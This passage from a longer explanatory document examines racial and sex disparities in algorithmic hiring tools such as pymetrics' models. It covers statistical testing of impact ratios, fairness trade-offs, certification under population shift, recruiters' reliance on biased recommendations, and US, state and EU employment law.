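| Finance job | 250 of 500 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Pooled | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 710 of 1,000 (71%) | Black applicants are the most selected group |

Most of the Black applicants in this example apply for the job that is easier to get, so their pooled rate is higher even though the finance job fails the four-fifths rule.

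Before this study, researchers at pymetrics had reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 between Black and White candidates for 52 models that employers used in 2019 and 2020. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this analysis gave only aggregate results, but the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.10 across models. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about a tenth of them would have been below 0.8, close to the share that the later study found. The company's average and the finding that many individual positions failed were therefore probably both accurate.

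US guidelines on employee selection apply to each job separately. The company's written procedure also called for separate tests for every combination of position and location, according to documents that Wilson and colleagues quote. New York City's guidance on bias audits, by contrast, appears to let vendors merge data from different employers. The company's procedure excluded any group that made up less than 2% of the available data, so for a position with 2,000 applicants of known race, it would have skipped a group of 35 people.

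Testing each position separately makes gaps harder to detect, because many positions have few applicants from a given group. If the selection rate is 58% for White applicants and 46% for Black applicants, the gap is statistically significant only with about 70 Black applicants, or more after correction. The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received about 490 applications from them on average, while the other positions analysed received no more than about 170. Some of the positions with fewer Black applicants may have had similar gaps that the test could not detect.

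### Why models that passed could fail in use

Chance probably explains some of the failures. Suppose a model's true selection rates are 60% for White applicants and 50% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.83. If 600 White and 150 Black people apply, random variation will push the measured ratio below 0.8 about a third of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction guards against flagging positions with no gap at all, so it does not prevent this. But this variation would produce ratios just below 0.8, not an average gap of 29 points.

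A more plausible explanation is that the applicants differed from the test group. The test group came from people who had applied to other companies through pymetrics and had answered its questions about sex and race. Pymetrics matched them to the new job by language and device, and only occasionally by region. Suppose White people score 0.2 standard deviations higher than Black people in the test group, but 0.5 higher among the applicants for a particular job. If half of the White people pass the cut-off in both cases, the impact ratio falls from 0.84 in the test group to 0.62 among the applicants, although the model has not changed.

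Two details fit this explanation. The data include 555 models for 1,746 positions, so a model served about three positions on average and could have passed with one pool of applicants and failed with another. The models also recommended about 58% of real applicants on average. If a score of 0.5 was meant to mark the middle of a reference group, real applicants must have scored differently from that group.

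The fixed cut-off of 0.5 could have added to the problem. It can be lenient for one pool of applicants and strict for another, and the same gap in scores gives a lower impact ratio when fewer people pass. Some clients also divided the recommended applicants into finer bands, and the study does not show how the groups fared at those stricter cut-offs.

A small test group is a less likely cause. With 10,000 people, each of the five racial categories would have about 2,000, and the standard error of an impact ratio near 0.8 would be about 0.03. But the search for a fair model used the same test group as the final check. A version with a true ratio of 0.77 has roughly a one in six chance of measuring above 0.8, and a search through many versions will tend to pick ones that scored well by chance. A second test group, kept back until the end, would avoid this. But this problem, like chance after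 release, explains mild failures better than large ones.

Some models may not have gone through the standard check. At least one client requested extensive changes to the adverse impact tests, and the auditors made no claims about customised models or models pymetrics built before or after their visit.

These explanations remain conjecture because Bommasani and colleagues could see the scores but not how pymetrics had developed each model. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need the original test result for every model that failed and a comparison of each model's results across its applicant pools.

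Pymetrics told its auditors that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. Neither team of researchers checked whether it did so or how long the failing models stayed in use.

### What the data leave open

About 60% of the applicants have no recorded race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it, and the company reported that more than 75% of people answered its survey. Most of the missing data therefore probably comes from employers that did not allow the question, so the results may not represent those employers. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have undercounted the affected people and positions, because many positions had too few applicants of known race to analyse. That is reasonable, but an undercount doesn't show whether the measured impact ratios are too high or too low.

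The study also does not measure validity. Neither did the audit, although Wilson and colleagues saw confidential validation results and urged pymetrics to publish them. In the one project with full data, the model had a 72% chance of ranking a random employee above a random outsider, which measures how closely people resemble current staff. Nobody outside the company can tell from these studies whether the rejected applicants would have done the job worse.

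The study compares groups with each other, not the models with the recruiters they replaced. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, nevertheless concludes that such tools increase racial bias. The summary also describes the 26% and 15% as shares of Black and Asian applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. The paper reports that 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group.

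The company's researchers argue that the tool should be compared with the tests employers would otherwise use. On cognitive ability tests, Black candidates score about one standard deviation lower than White candidates on average. A cut-off that half of the White candidates pass would admit 16% of the Black candidates, an impact ratio of 0.32, which is far worse than the pooled ratio of 0.90. This is a good argument for the method on average, provided that the games predict performance about as well as the tests do, but it is a weaker defence of how the tool treated people who applied to the 82 positions.

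The company also deserves credit for making the study possible. Under the data agreement, it could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings. The researchers worry that the results will discourage other vendors from sharing data.

### Applicants who failed everywhere

When many employers use the same vendor, a person who does badly on one of its models may do badly on all of them. Applicants could play pymetrics' games only once every 330 days, and the company reused their results for every application in that period. Bommasani and colleagues also found 42 models that were shared by different employers, each of which would give an applicant the same score at every company using it.

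Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had rejected 42% of applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, which is also more than chance would produce but amounts to only about 21 people.

The researchers found no such excess in the data from Kline and colleagues' experiment, where rejections at different companies were close to independent. Some of those companies also used screening algorithms, though probably from different vendors. However, the comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who screened independently would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Without a measure of applicants' quality,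 the researchers can't separate this effect from the effect of sharing a vendor.

To find out whether any applicant would be rejected by every model, the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with all the models it could still run. Of the 939 people with results, none failed all 495 models, and the least successful person passed 52. Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers also limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced. Under this limit, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

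Checks on single models cannot detect this problem. Suppose ten models each reject 40% of every group. If their decisions are independent, about one applicant in 10,000 will fail all ten. If they all reject the same people, 40% of applicants will fail all ten. Every model has an impact ratio of 1.00 in both cases. A vendor can find the difference only by running the same applicants through many of its models and counting how many are rejected by all of them.

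## What can be guaranteed before release, and on what assumptions

Pymetrics tested its models' selection rates before release, yet Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact against Black applicants in more than a tenth of the positions they analysed. Any guarantee from passing a test holds only under that test's conditions, which differ between techniques.

### What each technique can establish

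Balancing guarantees the least. It equalises outcomes in the training data, which puts no limit on the gap in the finished model's selections.

Zhang and colleagues note that training a model under a fairness constraint can put a mathematical bound on adverse impact. The bound applies to the training records, at the cut-off used in training. It extends to applicants only if there are enough records and the applicants come from the same population as the people in them. In hiring, those records usually describe current or past employees, whom the employer has already selected. Zhang and colleagues assumed that employees and applicants come from the same population so that they could study predictive bias on its own, but an employer has to check that assumption.

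A paired-résumé test can put an upper bound on how often a particular cue changes a decision. Suppose a tester swaps the names on 3,000 résumés picked at random from an employer's files and no decision changes. If the true rate of changed decisions were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The result applies only to those names, that prompt, that version of the model and résumés like the ones in the files, so it doesn't cover other cues, such as maternity leave.

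### How uncertain an impact ratio is

Suppose a model advances 500 of 1,000 majority applicants and 45 of 100 minority applicants. The impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90, a comfortable pass. To find the uncertainty, the developer can work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is approximately

SE = √((1 − p₁) / (n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂) / (n₂p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. Here it is √(0.5/500 + 0.55/45) = 0.115. The 95% confidence interval is 0.90 × e^(±1.96 × 0.115), or about 0.72 to 1.13. The data fit a model that fails the four-fifths rule, and they also fit one that favours the minority.

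*Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives a symmetric interval for the ratio itself, which in this example runs from about 0.70 to 1.10. Both formulas are approximations for large samples.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 100 minority applicants. With 10,000 majority applicants instead of 1,000, the first interval would still run from 0.72 to 1.12. To raise its lower end to 0.8 at the same selection rates, the developer would need about 370 minority applicants and 3,700 majority applicants.

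Significance tests can miss adverse impact when the sample is small. Collins and Morris (2008) compared several tests in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* and found them of limited value because of their low power. With 1,000 majority and 100 minority applicants, a model with a true selection-rate ratio of 0.80 would show a significant gap a little under half the time. A finding of "no significant adverse impact" may therefore mean only that the sample included few minority applicants.

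When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the US regulation that Watkins and colleagues reproduce allows evidence from a longer period, or from use of the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. This can help a vendor that has already sold a model to several employers. The circumstances must be similar because pooling data from unlike jobs can hide a disparity.

Confidence intervals also help identify verdicts that could change for trivial reasons. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), researchers ran the same models under different numerical settings and checked whether gaps between groups stayed within a limit of 0.05. Six of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval included the limit changed, while none of the other 43 did. The data were not from hiring, and the researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, but the finding is a good reason to distrust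 a narrow pass.

The audit criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) require error bars on impact ratios. When software has guessed applicants' sex or race, the criteria also require the auditor to carry the errors in those guesses through to the ratio.

### Crossing sex, race and age

The uncertainty grows quickly when a developer looks at combinations of characteristics. Suppose a test sample has 2,000 people, all Black or white. Half are women, a tenth are Black and a fifth are 40 or older, and these characteristics are independent of each other. The model advances 45% of each group in the table and 50% of the comparison group:

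| Group | People | Comparison group | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black applicants | 200 | 1,800 white applicants | 0.90 | 0.77–1.06 |
| Black women | 100 | 900 white men | 0.90 | 0.72–1.13 |
| Black women aged 40 or older | 20 | 720 white men under 40 | 0.90 | 0.55–1.47 |

Real populations can have many more combinations of characteristics. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 for a European audit with three yes-or-no characteristics, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, before including age. A sample of 10,000 people would have an average of about four people per combination.

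A statistical test can't detect bias against a group that is too small, even if the model rejects every member. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes how to calculate the minimum size. If a model advances half of all applicants, it would reject all four members of a group by chance one time in 16, which isn't significant at the 5% level. If the model advances only a tenth of applicants, even rejecting all 28 members of a group wouldn't be significant.

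One published remedy multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. If a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is only 0.7 percentage points. Collecting more records from that group would increase the weighted gap, so a developer could pass the test by not collecting them.

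They propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead, and describe two ways to apply it. An "optimist" passes the model unless the data prove that some group falls below the minimum, while a "pessimist" passes it only if the data prove that every group is above. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 80% and the model is right about 18 of a group's 20 members. The optimist passes it, but the pessimist doesn't because the lower confidence limit is 79%. If the model is right about 90 of 100 members, the limit rises to 85% and both pass it. Like the confidence-interval rule for paired tests, the pessimist's rule gives developers a reason to collect more data, but it will block many models that are fair to small groups.

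*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends a third verdict, "unresolved", for groups that are too small to certify. It then recommends collecting more data, pooling related groups, or examining how the procedure works and which features it uses. Paired tests can also help, because a tester can write thousands of résumés that suggest a Black woman over 40 even if only 20 such women have ever applied. These tests show how the model reacts to those cues, but not whether its selection rates are equal across groups.

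### Why fairness criteria conflict

Even with unlimited data, one model can't meet every reasonable standard of fairness. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 in A and 300 in B would perform well. A model that predicted performance perfectly would advance exactly those people, giving an impact ratio of 0.60. To advance 400 from each group, the employer would have to reject 100 of group A's 500 good performers (a fifth) and advance 100 of group B's 700 poor ones (a seventh).

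Real models make mistakes, and a developer can influence how those mistakes fall on the two groups. The last two rows of this table show imperfect models that reject a fifth of the good performers in each group:

| Model | Impact ratio | Good performers rejected (A, B) | Poor performers advanced (A, B) | Advanced applicants who perform well (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect prediction | 0.60 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
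| Perfect prediction, equal selection rates | 1.00 | 20%, 0% | 0%, 14% | 100%, 75% |
| Equal error rates | 0.76 | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 63% |
| Equal success among those advanced | 0.60 | 20%, 20% | 27%, 11% | 75%, 75% |

The third model advances good performers at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for poor performers, but the people it advances from group B do worse on average than those from group A. The fourth removes this gap by advancing a smaller share of group B's poor performers than of group A's.

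No amount of tuning will produce a model that passes on every column. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation that connects them. In hiring terms it is

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

where f is the share of poor performers whom the model advances, p is the share of the group who would perform well, v is the share of advanced applicants who perform well, and m is the share of good performers whom the model rejects. For the fourth model, group A's f is 1 × 1/3 × 0.8 = 27%, and group B's is 3/7 × 1/3 × 0.8 = 11%. If p differs between groups and v is the same, then f and m can't both be equal, unless the model never advances a poor performer or advances nobody.

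*Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that a model can equalise v and m alone, but only by treating poor performers in the two groups unequally. A group's selection rate is p(1 − m)/v, so when v and m are equal across groups, the impact ratio is the ratio of their p values, 0.3/0.5 = 0.60, however accurate the model is.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

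- Of the people in each group with a score of 70%, 70% should turn out to perform well, and likewise for every other score. (This is called calibration, and it means there is no predictive bias.)
- Good performers should have the same average score in both groups.
- Poor performers should have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same share of good performers. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to p, its share of good performers. If good performers average a and poor performers average b in both groups, then p = pa + (1 − p)b. Two different values of p can satisfy this equation only if a is 1 and b is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when one of those exceptions nearly holds. The theorem applies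 to scores from any source, so replacing the model with human judges would not avoid it.

Both results assume that the record of who performs well is correct. If supervisors underrate group B and half of its members would actually do well, then the groups don't differ, and a model could in principle meet all the conditions when measured against true performance but appear to violate them when measured against the recorded ratings. If the difference is real, the employer has to decide which kind of unfairness it most wants to avoid.

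### Passing a paired test and having equal selection rates

A model can pass every name-swap test and still have adverse impact, like the earlier one that ignored names but marked down employment gaps. A model can also fail a name-swap test without having adverse impact, as in the earlier example where a penalty for female names cancelled out women's better qualifications and left the impact ratio at 1.00.

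A model can pass both McNemar's test and the four-fifths rule even when swapping names changes 10% of its decisions, half in each direction. *Bias in the Tails* calls this "symmetric instability".

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) connects the two kinds of test by splitting a difference in scores between groups into a part that comes through qualifications, a part that comes through names and addresses, and any direct effect of the characteristic itself. Suppose men average 70 and women 64. Giving the women's résumés men's names and addresses might raise their average by one point if their qualifications stay the same, but by three if their qualifications already match the men's. The method averages the two, so names and addresses account for two points of the six-point gap. If there is no direct effect, qualifications account for the other four.

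This calculation needs résumés in which education, experience, names and addresses go together as they do in real life. Yu and colleagues built 60,800 of them for five occupations from US population statistics. They tested eight models and identified five patterns of discrimination that comparisons of overall outcomes miss. The method can help show what to fix, but its results depend on how the tester classifies each feature. Yu and colleagues count education and experience as legitimate and acknowledge that other classifications are possible. If a job doesn't need a degree, a gap caused by requiring one may still be unfair.

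### When the applicants, cut-off, prompt or model change

| What changes | A measured impact ratio | A paired-test result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant pool | May change if the people within a group differ | May change if more résumés fall near the cut-off |
| Cut-off | Usually changes if the groups' scores differ | May change, because a small penalty matters only near the cut-off |
| Prompt | Needs a new test | Needs a new test |
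| Underlying model | Needs a new test | Needs a new test |

The last two rows need new tests because a bias can appear or reverse. This happened when Karvonen and Marks added company details to a prompt, and between GPT-3.5-turbo and the later models that Gao and colleagues compared it with. An employer that rents a model should stay on one version, if the provider allows it, and repeat the tests before accepting an update.

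A change in the applicant pool is harder to notice. Suppose a model advances 60% of people with five years' experience and 30% of those without. In the test sample, 50% of men and 40% of women have that experience, so the selection rates are 45% and 42%, and the impact ratio is 0.93. If twice as many women apply but 40% of them still have the experience, the ratio stays at 0.93. If the employer recruits at women's colleges and only 10% of the new pool of women have the experience, their selection rate falls to 33% and the ratio to 0.73. Under the regulation, a larger difference might not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made the pool of female or minority candidates atypical.

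### Certifying fairness for a population that may shift

Some researchers have tried to prove that a model will stay fair when the population changes. How much they can prove depends on what they assume will stay the same.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, consider the case where only the size of each group changes. If a model advances 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and group 1 makes up a share π of the applicants, the overall selection rate is 0.8 − 0.4π. As π goes from 0 to 1, the rate falls from 80% to 40%, a change equal to the gap between the groups. A model with no gap has the same overall rate whatever the mix. Their training method uses this fact to give guarantees for every mix, without knowing which one the employer will face. The guarantees assume that the makeup of each group stays the same, so they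 cover the doubling of women applicants above but not the recruitment drive.

The applicant mix can also change along a characteristic the developer isn't checking. Suppose a model advances 50% of men of either race, 48% of white women and 30% of Black women. Women's impact ratio is 0.92 if 10% of applicants of each sex are Black, but 0.78 if half are.

*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents Shifty, a family of algorithms designed for this situation. The user gives a range for the new mix, such as 10% to 50% Black, and a limit on unfairness. Shifty trains a candidate model, then reweights the test records to imitate possible future mixes. For the 50% mix, each Black person's record counts five times as much as before. Shifty then calculates an upper confidence bound on unfairness for the worst mix in the range and releases the model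 only if that bound is within the user's limit. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". At a 95% confidence level, the chance that it releases a model that breaks the limit after the shift is at most 5%.

In tests on census data and Brazilian university records, models trained with Shifty stayed within their limits, while models from earlier methods sometimes exceeded them. With enough data, Shifty's models were as accurate as models without such a guarantee. The researchers created the shifts by resampling the data to match their assumptions, so the tests show that the method works when those assumptions hold, but not whether real applicant pools would meet them. The version they tested also relies on a statistical test that is exact only for normally distributed data.

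If people within a group may change too, the guarantee becomes much weaker. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive limits of the form

later gap ≤ current gap + L · B

where B limits how far each group's population can move and L measures how fast the gap can grow as it does. A simple bound of this kind shows the difficulty. If each group's population changes by no more than 3%, its selection rate can move by no more than three percentage points. Rates of 50% and 45% could then become 53% and 42%, and the impact ratio could fall from 0.90 to 0.79. A shift too small for most employers to notice is enough to void the guarantee.

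Chen and colleagues tested their approach on income-prediction models trained on 2014 census data for US states and applied to 2018 data. They could estimate usable limits even when their simplifying assumptions held only approximately. An employer still has the problem of choosing B, because it must decide how different its future applicants could be without having seen them.

A certificate may also cover something other than selection rates. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022), for example, gives an upper limit on a model's prediction error across all "fair" populations within a set distance of the training data. An employer should check what a certificate covers before treating it as a guarantee about the impact ratio.

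### What recruiters do with the recommendations

A guarantee about a model covers its recommendations, but in many companies a recruiter makes the decision. Employers often expect recruiters to catch a model's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. All five had male names. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

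Each participant did one task without recommendations and three with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers based the moderate level on three real embedding models, which favoured white candidates about three quarters of the time. They also tested the same level of bias in the other direction. These are the estimated chances that participants chose more white than non-white candidates:

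| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Usually favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, people favoured white candidates at about the same rate as the recommendations did. If the bias was complete, they resisted slightly but still mostly followed the recommendations. For high-status jobs, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the system recommended only non-white ones.

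Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand seemed to make participants' choices about 13% less stereotyped, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. This is weak support for bias training as a safeguard.

The participants were not professional recruiters, although previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. The candidates were also about equally qualified, so participants could follow a recommendation without choosing a weaker candidate. Recruiters may resist recommendations more when one candidate is clearly better, and Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on AI when the task was easy. Wilson's team also dropped about a third of the trials, some because participants chose the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in the recommendations. These problems probably don't explain effects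 this large, but the 90% figure is a poor forecast for a real hiring team.

Earlier studies differ on whether people amplify or reduce a model's bias. One of them, *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, let participants decide whether to use a model's predictions, which may be closer to how some recruiters work.

Recruiters can also introduce bias even when the model has none. If a model advances half of the men and half of the women, and recruiters then interview 90% of those men and 70% of those women, the final rates are 45% and 35%, an impact ratio of 0.78. Ratios multiply across stages, so a model with a ratio of 0.90 followed by recruiters with a ratio of 0.85 gives 0.77 overall, which fails the four-fifths rule even though each stage passes it. Before release, an employer can test the combined process by giving its own recruiters matched résumés with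 the model's real recommendations and comparing whom they choose to interview.

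## What the law allows, requires and credits

US law limits how an employer may close a gap found in testing. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, forbids disparate treatment by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also makes employers liable for adverse impact that they can't justify. A developer therefore risks an adverse impact claim by ignoring a gap, and a disparate treatment claim by taking account of race or sex to close it.

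### Limits on balancing

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting test scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can't, for example, add three points to every woman's score. The text doesn't mention training data.

In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court considered promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.54. The city feared a lawsuit and discarded the results. The Court held 5–4 that discarding them was disparate treatment. An employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for adverse impact. A low ratio is not enough, because the exam may be job-related and there may be no equally valid alternative. But the Court also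 wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

Timing therefore matters for a hiring model. A developer who finds a low ratio on old records can still change the model. If the employer has already scored this month's applicants, discarding their scores because too few Black applicants passed would look much like New Haven's decision. Replacing the model for the next round is probably safer. In Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department (2013), a federal appeals court rejected a white officer's challenge to the city's decision to adopt a new promotion exam and stop using the old list.

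Federal law is looser for age and disability. The 1991 ban on adjusting scores covers neither. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the federal age statute does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. People without disabilities can't sue under the Americans with Disabilities Act for being treated worse than disabled people. A developer can therefore balance records in favour of applicants over 40 with less federal risk, though state law may be stricter.

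### Training with group data and scoring without it

No court appears to have decided whether Title VII allows a developer to use race or sex in training a model that then scores everyone by the same formula.

The closest precedent in favour of balancing training data is Hayden v. County of Nassau (1999). The county gave a 25-part police exam but counted only nine parts, which it chose partly to reduce adverse impact. A federal appeals court found no disparate treatment and no altered scores, because the county marked every candidate the same way. A model trained on balanced data also gives identical applicants identical scores. Pauline Kim, a law professor, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that no applicant is entitled to the particular model that unadjusted data would have produced. Employers are also expected under disparate-impact law to compare groups' results and consider changing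 their methods, which would make little sense if doing so were itself illegal.

The argument against depends on why the developer chose the formula. In constitutional cases, a rule that is neutral on its face still discriminates intentionally if officials adopted it because of its effect on a group. A rejected white applicant could ask a court to apply the same reasoning to Title VII. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court warned universities not to do indirectly what they may not do directly. The applicant could also cite Zhang and colleagues' derivation, in which the best constrained score adds a bonus proportional to the estimated probability that a candidate belongs to the minority. A court could see that bonus as a score adjustment based on a guess about race.

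Jason Bent took a middle position in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), arguing that the law leaves room for such training as voluntary affirmative action. In United Steelworkers v. Weber (1979) and Johnson v. Transportation Agency (1987), the Supreme Court allowed voluntary plans that addressed a marked imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs without unduly harming other workers. That route is now riskier because the EEOC (2026) rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, finding that they contradicted Title VII and later Supreme Court decisions. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defense. The rescission does not reverse Weber or Johnson, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out, but the current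 Supreme Court might read them narrowly.

The case for lawfulness seems strongest when the developer has evidence that the recorded outcomes were biased, because correcting them makes the model better at finding capable people. It is weakest when the same gap appears in reliable measures of output and the developer removes it anyway. This table gives a rough ranking of the risk for race and sex, based on the statutes and cases above:

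| Step, taken before scoring applicants | Position under federal law |
| --- | --- |
| Measuring selection rates or running paired tests | Lawful, since it changes nobody's score |
| Choosing a better target or deleting an irrelevant proxy | Low risk |
| Adding a twin of every résumé with the cue swapped | Low risk, since every record gets the same treatment |
| Reweighing or copying records by group, or penalising group gaps | Undecided |
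| Relabelling past outcomes by group | Undecided, and hard to defend without evidence that the outcomes were wrong |
| Giving the model race or sex, or using separate cut-offs | Generally unlawful |

### Less discriminatory alternatives

Under Title VII, once an applicant has shown that a particular practice causes adverse impact, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less adverse impact.

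The applicant has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, so Title VII creates no separate duty to search for one. Under the Uniform Guidelines, however, employers should investigate alternatives when they validate a test. Developers also produce alternatives when they try different settings. In HireVue's tests on teachers, a light penalty narrowed the gap between Black and White applicants with almost no loss of validity. An employer that used the model without a penalty would struggle to explain why it had rejected the lightly penalised one. A stronger penalty lowered validity further, and the parties would have a real dispute over how much validity an employer must give up.

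A balanced final result does not excuse a biased screening step. The Supreme Court held in Connecticut v. Teal (1982) that a state agency could not defend a written test with adverse impact by promoting enough Black candidates afterwards. An employer therefore can't rely on recruiters to offset a model's disparity later.

To defend against a disparate-impact claim about age, an employer has to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Some federal appeals courts don't let job applicants bring these claims at all.

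### Federal enforcement since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. That September, the EEOC told its offices to close pending charges that relied on disparate impact, leaving the workers who had filed them to sue on their own.

The Uniform Guidelines are still in place, but the EEOC plans to withdraw them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists two actions. The first would rescind the agency's guidance on validating tests, with a final rule planned for November 2026 to take effect in January 2027. No final rule appears to have been issued by early December. The second would end the duty to keep validation documents and records that allow analysis by race and sex, and was only at the proposal stage. If both take effect, employers will keep their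 statutory defence but lose the standard method for proving it, and courts may or may not continue to treat that method's principles as persuasive.

The EEOC also voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to end the annual EEO-1 report, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Since 1966, larger employers have had to use this form to count their workers by race, sex and job category. The agency had argued that the data are unnecessary and the burden on employers too great, Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. Its July proposal also covered related recordkeeping rules, according to Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein in *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*. The form counts employees in ten broad categories, so it could never show how a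 model treated applicants. But an employer that also stops collecting applicants' race and sex will no longer be able to measure selection rates by race and sex.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that existing civil rights law remains one of the few checks on automated hiring. As federal agencies step back, most enforcement will have to come from private lawsuits and the states.

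### What city, state and European rules require

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Bias testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Independent audit within the past year, with no pass mark |
| California employment regulations | In force since October 2025 | Optional, but counts as evidence |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court delays it | No general duty to test |
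| EU AI Act, rules for hiring systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Providers must check data for bias and address it |

New York City's audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. For tools that output a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Impact ratios can be much better at the median than at a strict cut-off. Employers may in some circumstances rely on an audit that pools data from several of a vendor's clients, but Bommasani and colleagues found failures in individual positions that pooling hid.

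This rule allows an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 to keep using the tool, but the published ratio is useful evidence for potential plaintiffs, which may help explain why so few employers publish anything. Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide whether theirs does. The city's enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

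Under regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, a court hearing a discrimination case can consider whether the employer tested its model, though the regulations don't require testing. The quality, scope and recency of the testing all matter, as do the results and the employer's response to them. A name-swap test of last year's model would therefore be weak evidence in a dispute over how the model treats employment gaps, and an employer that found a large disparity between groups and released the model anyway might be worse off for having tested. The Council also warns that a tool measuring reaction time may discriminate against people with certain disabilities. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

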